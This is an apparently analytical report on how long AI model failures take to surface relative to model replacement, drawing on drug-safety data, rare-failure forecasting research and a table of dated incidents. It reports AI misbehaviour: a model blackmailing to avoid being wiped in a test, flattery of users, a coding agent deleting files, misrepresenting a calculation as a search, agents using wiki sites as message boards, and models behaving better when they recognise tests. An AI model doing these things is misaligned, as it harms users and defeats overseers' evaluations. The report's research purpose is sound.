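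People's habits also change over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) follows a 0.1% sample of users who opened accounts between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, they were sending 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first four weeks. New users reach the more unusual tasks only after several months, by which time the developer has probably released at least one newer model.

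This delay matters less for a chat service with many long-standing users, who bring their habits to each new model and can try unusual tasks on its first day. At an organisation adopting AI for the first time, nearly everyone starts with a narrow range of tasks.

### Failures that nobody reports

A failure that occurs still has to come to the developer's attention. Somebody must notice it and report it, and somebody must trace it to the right model. Let d be the probability that all three happen. If people notice 20% of failures, report 10% of those they notice, and the developer can trace half of the reports, then d is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1%. The chance of detecting at least one failure becomes

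1 − (1 − dp)^n

and the upper bound after n tasks with no detected failure becomes 3/(dn). With d at 1%, it takes 100 times as many tasks to reach the same bound. If users have no way of noticing a failure at all, d is zero and more use doesn't help.

Some evidence suggests that d is low for medical chatbots. *Do No Harm?* (2026) applied four automatic measures of hallucination (false or invented content) to the 1,000 most popular medical chatbots in its sample. All four had negligible correlations with how many conversations a chatbot had (between −0.035 and 0.006) and with its positive and negative reviews (between −0.045 and 0.073). The number of reviews closely followed the number of conversations. Chatbots that made more mistakes apparently didn't get noticeably more complaints.

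The correlations don't give a value for d. Automatic measures of hallucination are imperfect, which would weaken any correlation, and some users may notice an error and leave. But the result suggests that star ratings and usage figures are a poor way to find medical errors.

Having experts check each answer raises d but makes n much smaller. In a pilot at Stanford, doctors used AI-written summaries of patients' hospital stays and reported any inaccuracies, hallucinations or omissions. Stanford University (2026) describes feedback on 100 summaries, which included reports of some omissions. Even if the doctors caught every error, a type of error that never appeared in those 100 summaries could still affect up to 3% of all such summaries.

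Drug-safety specialists have the same difficulty with voluntary reports. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance warns against using the rate of spontaneous reports to estimate how common a side effect is. An AI developer that receives ten complaints about a fault likewise can't tell whether it happened ten times or 10,000 without an estimate of d.

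### Three users of the same model

In an example that combines these conditions, a developer releases a successor after three months (day 90) and withdraws the original model after 13 months (day 390). A consumer chat product switches to each new model on its release day, a firm takes five weeks to switch each time, and a hospital takes nine months to adopt its first model. The task volumes and detection probabilities (d) are invented, with d lowest for casual users and highest for clinicians who check the output.

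| | Consumer product | Firm | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day of use | 0 | 35 | 270 |
| Last day of use | 90 | 125 | 390 |
| Tasks a day | 10 million | 2,000 | 250 |
| Detection probability, d | 0.1% | 10% | 20% |
| Tasks before the successor | 900 million | 110,000 | 0 |
| Tasks before withdrawal | 900 million | 180,000 | 30,000 |

The next table gives the chance that each user detects at least one failure by each deadline. The failure rates are for that user's own setting, and the last column is for harm that becomes visible six months after the task.

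| User and deadline | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000, visible after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer product, before the successor | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 9% | 0 |
| Consumer product, before withdrawal | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 9% | Over 99.9% |
| Firm, before the successor | Over 99.9% | 67% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Firm, before withdrawal | Over 99.9% | 83% | 0.2% | Over 99.9% |
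| Hospital, before the successor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital, before withdrawal | 99.8% | 45% | 0.06% | 0 |

The consumer product will almost certainly expose common faults before the successor arrives. A one-in-ten-million fault will occur about 90 times in 900 million tasks, but with d at 0.1%, the chance that anyone notices, reports and traces even one case is only 9%. Raising d to about 3.3% would lift that chance to 95% without any additional use.

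The firm sees common faults before the successor's release but could easily miss a one-in-10,000 fault. It gets a little more evidence because it keeps using the old model until day 125, while it prepares the next swap. The table may overstate how well the firm and the consumer product would detect harm that appears after six months. By then both have moved to another model, so it is harder to trace the harm to the model that caused it.

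For the hospital, timing matters more than volume. It does not use the model before the successor arrives, and any harm that takes six months to appear would first show up on day 450, 60 days after withdrawal. Five such hospitals together would have a 95% chance of detecting the one-in-10,000 fault before withdrawal. But even 500 on the same schedule would detect nothing before day 90 and no delayed harm before day 390.

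A pilot gives a hospital some experience with a model before full deployment, though usually not much. *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* (Griot et al.) describes an assistant that a small group of clinicians tested for a month before the hospital offered it to all staff. A group like that running 20 tasks a day would complete 600 in 30 days. Even if it detected every failure, finding none would still be consistent with a failure rate of one in 200.

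### Predicting rare failures from smaller samples

Developers can sometimes estimate how likely a failure is before anyone has seen it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method based on the fact that a model may give different answers to the same query. A query that usually gets a safe answer might get a harmful one once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. They measure it for each test query, then estimate how high it would be for the riskiest query in a much larger set.

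Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. For the riskiest queries, Jones and colleagues found that it roughly follows a power law:

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

They estimate C and k from the ten riskiest test queries and then extend the curve. Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−4. The exponent shrank by a third, from 6 to 4, when n grew tenfold. Shrinking it by a third twice more gives about 2.67 for one query in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would therefore produce the harmful answer about once in 60 attempts, even if none of the 1,000 test queries had produced it.

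The overall risk from n different queries, each asked once, is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

which is the earlier formula with a separate probability for each query. This risk can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous, because many small probabilities add up.

Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries rather than only the riskiest.

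A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, since a forecast of one in 60 could mean anything from one in six to one in 600. Most of the tests measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because generating and checking thousands of full answers would have taken far more resources. In a smaller test with full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest query would succeed on more than half of attempts.

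The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that users use new models in new settings. A sample of consumer chats would therefore reveal little about queries from a bank's fraud department. Jones and colleagues also tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than their samples, so forecasts for billions of queries depend on the same curve holding well beyond that range.

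Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed to estimate elicitation probabilities. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, and sample from that version. They then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the unsafe version. If the unsafe version produces 50 harmful answers in 500 attempts, and each was 1,000 times less likely from the original, the estimate for the original is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000. Asking the original model 500 times would usually produce no harmful answers.

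This approach needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeated questioning. The same experiments showed how easily a short test can miss a fault. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took one answer to each, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when they took 10,000 to each. Rewording one request about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when thousands of people ask in their own words.

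Angell and colleagues tested only small models, with single questions and no extended reasoning. Their method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed frontier models. Work on even rarer events is at an earlier stage. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimated probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion by breaking a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, nine steps with a one-in-ten chance each make a one-in-a-billion event. The study used transformers (the type of neural network behind language models) with one to four layers, and estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice, which is much simpler than judging whether an answer is harmful. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that methods from statistical physics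 and computational chemistry could also help estimate rare events.

OpenAI has tried a more direct approach on frontier models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real conversations with an older model, remove its last answer and have the new model write a replacement. An automated grader checks the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compare the results with what happens after release. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

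OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of how often each misbehaviour would occur were wrong by a median factor of 1.5. When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the simulation usually predicted correctly whether it would rise or fall. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model.

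The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They have since fixed what they think was the main cause, but websites, files and other tools that keep changing are still difficult to reproduce.

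Simulated deployment is also harder for a model to recognise as a test than traditional evaluations are. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, the model labelled as tests about 5% of real conversations, about 5% of simulated ones and nearly 100% of traditional evaluations. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, which would make the results misleading even if the questions were realistic.

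OpenAI says its simulation method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. The main forecasts also exclude ChatGPT Enterprise, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so they leave out much of the use by firms, banks and hospitals.

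Outside researchers can get rougher estimates from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. OpenAI calls the WildChat forecasts surprisingly accurate, but they too cover only ordinary chat. A hospital or bank would need a similar collection from its own work, which it can build only once people there have started using AI.

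### How long drug safety problems take to surface

Medicine has much longer experience of finding faults after release. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed 52 cancer drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved through a faster route between 2011 and 2020. By April 2025 the FDA had taken safety action on 36 of them, usually by adding a warning. Among those 36, the median time from approval to the first action was 2.2 years, and for a quarter it was 1.3 years or less.

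The recent frontier models described earlier were available for a median of 389 days. If their faults took as long to prompt action as the cancer drugs' faults did, developers would have withdrawn most of the models before the first warning.

The rule of three helps explain why so many problems appear after approval. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* found that the main trials behind accelerated approvals had a median of 164 patients and lasted a median of 10 months. A side effect that never appeared among 164 patients could still affect up to 1.8% of people who take the drug, and one that took a year to develop would probably not appear in a 10-month trial.

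Looking harder for failures also seems to help expose them. Of the 13 drugs for which the FDA made a safety analysis a condition of accelerated approval, 12 later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. But the FDA may have asked for these analyses where it already suspected a problem, so they may not explain the whole difference.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Cancer drugs reach far fewer people than a popular model, and their side effects can take months or years to develop. A developer can search millions of conversations for a fault within days and add a filter without withdrawing the model. Mooghali and colleagues also measured when the regulator acted, which may be long after doctors first noticed a problem. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found that, among withdrawn drugs launched after 1960, the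 median time from launch was four years to the first reported reaction and ten years to the first withdrawal.

Other differences make failures easier to find in drugs than in AI models. A drug's chemical composition stays the same while it is on sale, so evidence about it can build up over decades, and regulators require companies to keep studying some drugs after approval. The drug figures probably greatly overstate how hard it is to detect an AI fault that users see immediately. They are a better guide to slow harms in places like hospitals, where few people use any one model and someone has to follow patients for months to discover the harm.

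## When known failures came to light

AI model failures with known dates are more direct evidence than drug withdrawals, although the record covers only a few years. Since 2023, developers, courts and security researchers have documented enough cases to compare surfacing time (the time from a model's release until a failure is publicly known) with the time until the next model is released.

### Nine dated failures

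The table below includes failures that meet three conditions. The failure affected a frontier model, or a product built on one, that customers could already use. The developer, a court filing or a security advisory described it publicly. Public records give the dates of both the release and that description.

Surfacing time ends on the day of that first description, so it can include weeks in which users were already complaining.

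| Failure | Model and release date | Publicly confirmed | Surfacing time, in days | Successor | Fix | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's chatbot turned hostile or strange in long chats | Early GPT-4, in Bing from 7 Feb 2023 | 15 Feb 2023 | 8 | GPT-4 Turbo, 6 Nov 2023 | 17 Feb 2023 | Consumer |
| Outsiders could have extracted data through Microsoft 365 Copilot | Model not named; product released 1 Nov 2023 | 11 Jun 2025 | 588 | Unknown | By 11 Jun 2025 | Enterprise |
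| An update made ChatGPT flatter its users | GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | 27 Apr 2025 | 349 | GPT-4.5, 27 Feb 2025 | 28–29 Apr 2025 | Consumer |
| Safeguards weakened in long conversations | GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | 26 Aug 2025 | 470 | GPT-4.5, 27 Feb 2025 | In stages from Sep 2025 | Consumer |
| ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins | GPT-5.1, 12 Nov 2025 | 29 Apr 2026 | 168 | GPT-5.2, 11 Dec 2025 | Mid-Mar 2026 (partial) | Consumer |
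| Claude Code reasoned too little by default | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 | 23 Apr 2026 | 77 | Opus 4.7, 16 Apr 2026 | 7 Apr 2026 | Coding agent |
| Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 | 23 Apr 2026 | 77 | Opus 4.7, 16 Apr 2026 | 10 Apr 2026 | Coding agent |
| An instruction to be brief made Claude Code's work worse | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 Apr 2026 | 23 Apr 2026 | 7 | Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | 20 Apr 2026 | Coding agent |
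| Codex deleted users' files | GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 Jul 2026 | 16 Jul 2026 | 7 | GPT-6, 3 Sep 2026 | Not dated | Coding agent |

Famous cases over-represent failures that are easy to see. Suppose a model has 100 faults, of which 20 are obvious at once and 80 are hard to notice. If half of the obvious faults become well known, but only one in 20 of the others, a list of famous cases will have ten obvious faults and four that were hard to notice. Faults that were obvious at once would make up 71% of the list, although they are only 20% of the model's faults.

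The table also leaves out failures that developers catch before release. For example, CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

### Failures that surfaced within days

Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. In a blog post eight days later, it said that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repeat itself or answer in a tone the company had not intended. The next day The New York Times published a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot told the columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". On 17 February Microsoft limited each session to five questions, which contained the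 problem without a change of model.

The GPT-4o case is better documented because OpenAI published a detailed account of what went wrong. OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

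OpenAI had checked the update in several ways:

- Automated tests on prepared questions generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- Safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. A model that flatters a well-meaning user could pass them.
- Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. Others were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody specifically reported sycophancy.
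- In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the update.

OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results from users and launched the update. A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because people often approve of answers that flatter them, and a more sycophantic model might have scored even better. The training had a similar weakness. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

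OpenAI monitored early usage, user feedback and internal signals for two days after the rollout. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a weekend of use covered far more people and situations than the A/B test. Complaints were widespread before the update was withdrawn (VentureBeat, 2025). By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear to OpenAI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged it publicly that day. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

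The fault came from an update within the GPT-4o generation, and the model's name did not change. GPT-4o was 346 days old when the rollout began. OpenAI had already made several major updates to it and did not announce this one in advance. The table shows 349 days because it counts from GPT-4o's release, but the faulty version was only three days old when Altman acknowledged the problem. A business using a pinned snapshot through the API would have noticed no change.

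Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that the US administration had asked OpenAI to delay the rollout of GPT-5.6, and that Altman said the company made "many changes" after discussions with officials. Within three days of the launch on 9 July 2026, the OECD's incident monitor had an entry about the model. The entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), describes reports from several developers who had lost files or whole databases.

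eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that one developer said the model had finished the task correctly and then started a cleanup that caused the damage. On 16 July Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who said the deletions were most common when users had given Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, full access to their computer and turned off its protections. Sottiaux said the model would try to make a temporary folder by changing the setting that tells programs where the user's home folder is, and then delete the real home folder by mistake.

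eWeek reports that OpenAI had documented related behaviour before the release. Public use showed what the behaviour could do on real computers and which settings made it dangerous.

Later updates made the model's name less informative here too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) explains that ChatGPT got new versions of GPT-5.6 on 6 August, while Codex kept the July versions. For a time, a complaint about "GPT-5.6 Sol" could therefore refer to either of two models.

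### Three faults in one coding agent

In early March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes the company had made to the software around its models.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, because long reasoning sometimes made the program seem frozen. In its tests, the lower setting had given slightly lower quality and much shorter waits for most tasks. Users disliked the change, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April.

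On 26 March Anthropic released a change intended to speed up old sessions. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once. A bug made it do so again at every later turn, so the model carried on working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

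On 16 April, the day Opus 4.7 came out, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, and quality fell by 3% in one of them. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

The three changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. The faults existed only in Claude Code and two related products, so using the same models through the API could not have exposed them.

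Anthropic explained the faults in Opus 4.6 a week after Opus 4.7 had replaced it. Sonnet 4.6, which had the same faults, was still the latest Sonnet model then, and remained so until 30 June. As part of its investigation, Anthropic asked both Opus models to review the code that had caused the memory bug, and only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

### Failures that took months

A harmless verbal habit in ChatGPT took much longer to explain than the missing files. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly familiar in conversation. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company checked for verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. The habit did not seem alarming at the time.

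Mentions of goblins rose further with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI investigated again and found that answers using an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Such mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy answers as in the rest. OpenAI withdrew the personality that month and published its explanation on 29 April. By then it had released several newer GPT models, and the latest, GPT-5.5, had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

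No single answer would have revealed this fault, because one goblin metaphor is unremarkable. OpenAI found it only by comparing word counts across a very large number of conversations. A hospital with a few hundred answers a day could not have made that comparison.

Harm in long conversations took even longer to surface. On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in a California court. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, encouraged him over months of conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death, but on the day of the filing it said publicly that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. Seven more lawsuits over GPT-4o followed in November.

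The press had reported on similar harms before the first lawsuit. In June 2025, a New York Times article described people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling", which prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy. If the failure surfaced with that article rather than the lawsuit, it took 396 days instead of 470, which is still longer than the typical model in the withdrawal table was available.

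The delay was partly due to a change in how people used the model. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, something it had seen less of a year earlier. Tests based on how people used GPT-4o at launch could easily have missed such conversations.

GPT-4o also stayed in use after its replacement. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025 but restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers after many users objected, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Concedes GPT-5 Was a Misfire, Bets on GPT-6*. The first lawsuit came 19 days after GPT-5's release.

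Careful measurement came later still, in October 2025, when GPT-4o was 17 months old. OpenAI reported that clinicians had compared GPT-4o's answers in difficult mental-health conversations with those of an updated GPT-5, and had judged that the newer model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers.

The slowest case in the table is a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. The flaw could have let an outsider obtain a company's data through the assistant without any action by an employee. Microsoft and Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it, and Microsoft said it knew of no affected customers. The 588 days between the product's release and the disclosure are an upper limit, because the flaw may have arrived with a later feature. Microsoft's advisory doesn't name the model Copilot was using, so it is unclear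 whether the flaw came to light before or after that model's successor was released.

### What incident databases add

Incident databases can be used to measure the delay from a harm to its report, but not from the model's release. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three databases into a list of 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Some records gave both the date the harm began and the date under which a database listed the incident. The median delay between the two was 117 days. A quarter of the delays were five days or less, and a quarter were 485 days or more.

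Recent models were superseded a median of 87 days after release and withdrawn after a median of 389. Even if every harm had begun on the day the model was released, more than half of these incidents would have been recorded after the model's successor arrived, and at least a quarter after the model was withdrawn. Many harms begin later, so the full time from release to recording would be longer.

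This comparison is rough, partly because the databases cover all kinds of AI, including systems that change much more slowly than chatbots. When the records gave only the year a harm began, Allmendinger and colleagues used 1 January, which overstates some delays. They also treated a later lawsuit as part of the original incident, so the list does not count the same harm twice.

Reporting delay varies greatly with the type of harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a mean delay of 170 days for 75 incidents with self-driving vehicles. For deepfakes, the median since 2021 was one day. A few very late reports can raise a mean a lot, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Still, a deepfake often becomes an incident because people are sharing it, and news of it can spread immediately.

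The same study tested how closely the AI Incident Database, which is built on news reports, tracks actual events. California requires companies that test self-driving vehicles to report every collision within ten days. From 2019 to early 2025, the database recorded at most four self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. Shifting one series by up to six months did not produce a statistically significant correlation either. Late reporting therefore can't explain most of the difference, and many collisions probably never reached the database.

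Faults in language models may be even less likely to reach a database. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that databases favour stories that are new or emotional or that involve serious harm, and tend to miss technical incidents in which nobody dies. It adds that reports can take days, weeks or months to appear. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) concludes that under-reporting is so common that a database probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, even if it counts some incidents twice.

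*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot investigate incidents that only the developer knows about. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues linked to companies that file with the US securities regulator, the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2%.

OpenAI has recently begun to disclose more. In September 2026 it confirmed that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, after Reuters had reported that they had taken over a German site earlier in the year (Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026)). Eleven days later it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 in those six months, so a behaviour it observed at the start would have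 become public three models later.

No US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident, according to Fortune (2026). The European Union's code of practice sets reporting deadlines of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for other serious harm, counted from when the developer becomes aware of the problem. These reports go to authorities, not to the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

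*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a European Commission form with separate fields for when an incident started, when it ended, when it was detected and which software version was involved. If the Commission published those fields, researchers would have much better data on delay and could calculate how long incidents took to surface in each version.

### Before or after the successor

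Eight of the nine failures in the table can be placed against a successor:

| When the failure surfaced | Failures |
|---|---|
| Before the successor's release | Bing's hostile chats; Claude Code's instruction to be brief; Codex's file deletions |
| After the successor's release, before retirement | GPT-4o's flattery; GPT-4o's weaker safeguards in long conversations; goblins; Claude Code's lower default reasoning; Claude Code's lost reasoning |
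| Only after retirement | None |

The flattery case could go in either of the first two rows. GPT-4.5 came out 59 days before Altman acknowledged the problem, but GPT-4o was still ChatGPT's default model and OpenAI was still updating it. If GPT-5 is counted as GPT-4o's successor instead of GPT-4.5, the split becomes four and four.

The two older Claude Code faults are also borderline, because Anthropic fixed both before Opus 4.7 came out but explained them only afterwards. In at least five of the nine cases, the developer had fully or partly fixed the fault before confirming it publicly. Public dates therefore make developers look slower to learn of faults than they were, but they are still the dates that matter to customers deciding whether to trust a model.

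None of the known failures surfaced only after the model was retired, but this is weak evidence that such late discoveries are rare. Of the models known to have had these failures, GPT-4 is the only one that its developer has fully withdrawn from its API, so failures in the others could not yet have surfaced after retirement.

Over all nine cases, the median surfacing time is 77 days, slightly less than the 87-day median time to a successor. Counting from the day the fault was introduced, where that is known, lowers the median to 28 days. Neither median describes a typical case well, because four failures surfaced within eight days of the fault's introduction and three took more than five months.

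Also, recent models can appear in this table only if their faults surfaced quickly. GPT-5.6 is less than five months old. If a fault in it took 470 days to surface, as the one in GPT-4o did, the fault would not become public until October 2027.

### Whether severity or setting predicts delay

Four of the nine failures were serious, involving lost data, exposed data or a risk to users' mental health. The two slowest cases, which were long conversations and Microsoft 365 Copilot, were both serious. So was the fastest, the flattering update, which was public three days after its rollout began. Even if severity had no effect on delay, the two slowest cases would both be serious one time in six, so this pattern could easily be chance.

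Faults in the coding agents surfaced 7 to 50 days after being introduced, a much narrower range than the 3 to 470 days for consumer chat. This may be partly because programmers inspect what an agent produces and quickly notice missing files. But three of the four coding-agent cases come from one company's post-mortem, so they are weak evidence about coding agents in general.

The order of the nine cases matches how long it takes one person to notice the harm more closely than it matches severity or setting. A deleted folder is obvious at once, while growing dependence on a chatbot happens in private and may take months to recognise. This explanation comes from the same nine cases, so it needs testing on others.

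Even the main split is very uncertain. Of the eight cases that can be placed, three came to light before the successor. If the eight were a random sample, that would be consistent with a true share of about 9% to 76%. They are not, and the bias towards visible failures probably makes the observed share too high.

The Copilot flaw is the only failure here from conventional business software, and security researchers, not customers, found it. No case comes from a hospital's records system or a bank's lending process. Such failures may be rare, but organisations also have little reason to publish them.

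## Whether early replacement loses the lessons

Of the eight failures whose timing can be compared with a successor's release, five became public only after the successor was released. This does little damage if developers can apply what they learned to the next model, but it matters much more if they have to build each new model's safety record from nothing.

### The developer learns, not the snapshot

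The best argument for fast replacement is that developers use the lessons from one model by replacing it with a retrained one. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) explains that a deployed model's weights are frozen, so it learns nothing from its users. If a coding assistant misuses a company's software library, it can keep doing so for as long as the company uses it, however often programmers correct it. Filters and new instructions can contain some faults, as Microsoft's limit on the length of Bing chats did, but a fault in the weights remains until the developer retrains the model.

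Much of what a developer knows also outlasts any one model, because mostly the same people train its successor, often with much of the same data and many of the same methods.

Anthropic's work on blackmail is a well-documented example. In one of its fictional test scenarios from 2025, a model working through a company's emails learned that an employee was about to wipe it and was having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test. Opus 4 was the newest Opus for only 75 days, but Anthropic kept working on the problem after it was replaced. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments behind the improvement and says that Anthropic has applied the resulting techniques to every production model since Opus 4.5.

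This is good evidence that a developer can carry a lesson from one model to another. It is weaker evidence for iterative deployment, because Anthropic found the blackmail in its own tests rather than through public use.

Developers may also be getting quicker at turning a known fault into a fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to build AI agents that looked for ways to train ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, out of another model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. The agents' best methods also reduced the faults on a test the agents had not trained against, in longer simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. All ten faults already had public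 tests, though, so somebody had to discover and define them first.

### Invented facts from one model to the next

Blackmail is a rare fault that Anthropic made a special effort to remove. Invented facts are a more ordinary one, and every developer has known about them for years. Artificial Analysis (2025) measures them with a test called AA-Omniscience, in which a model may decline to answer. The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model did not get right:

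hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals to answer)

If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines ten, its rate is 30/40, or 75%. Published results for recent models are:

| Developer | Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.2% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% |
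| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 48% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 86% |

The figures for Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 come from arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026). The figure for Carbon predates the model's release and comes from Voss's *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (2026).

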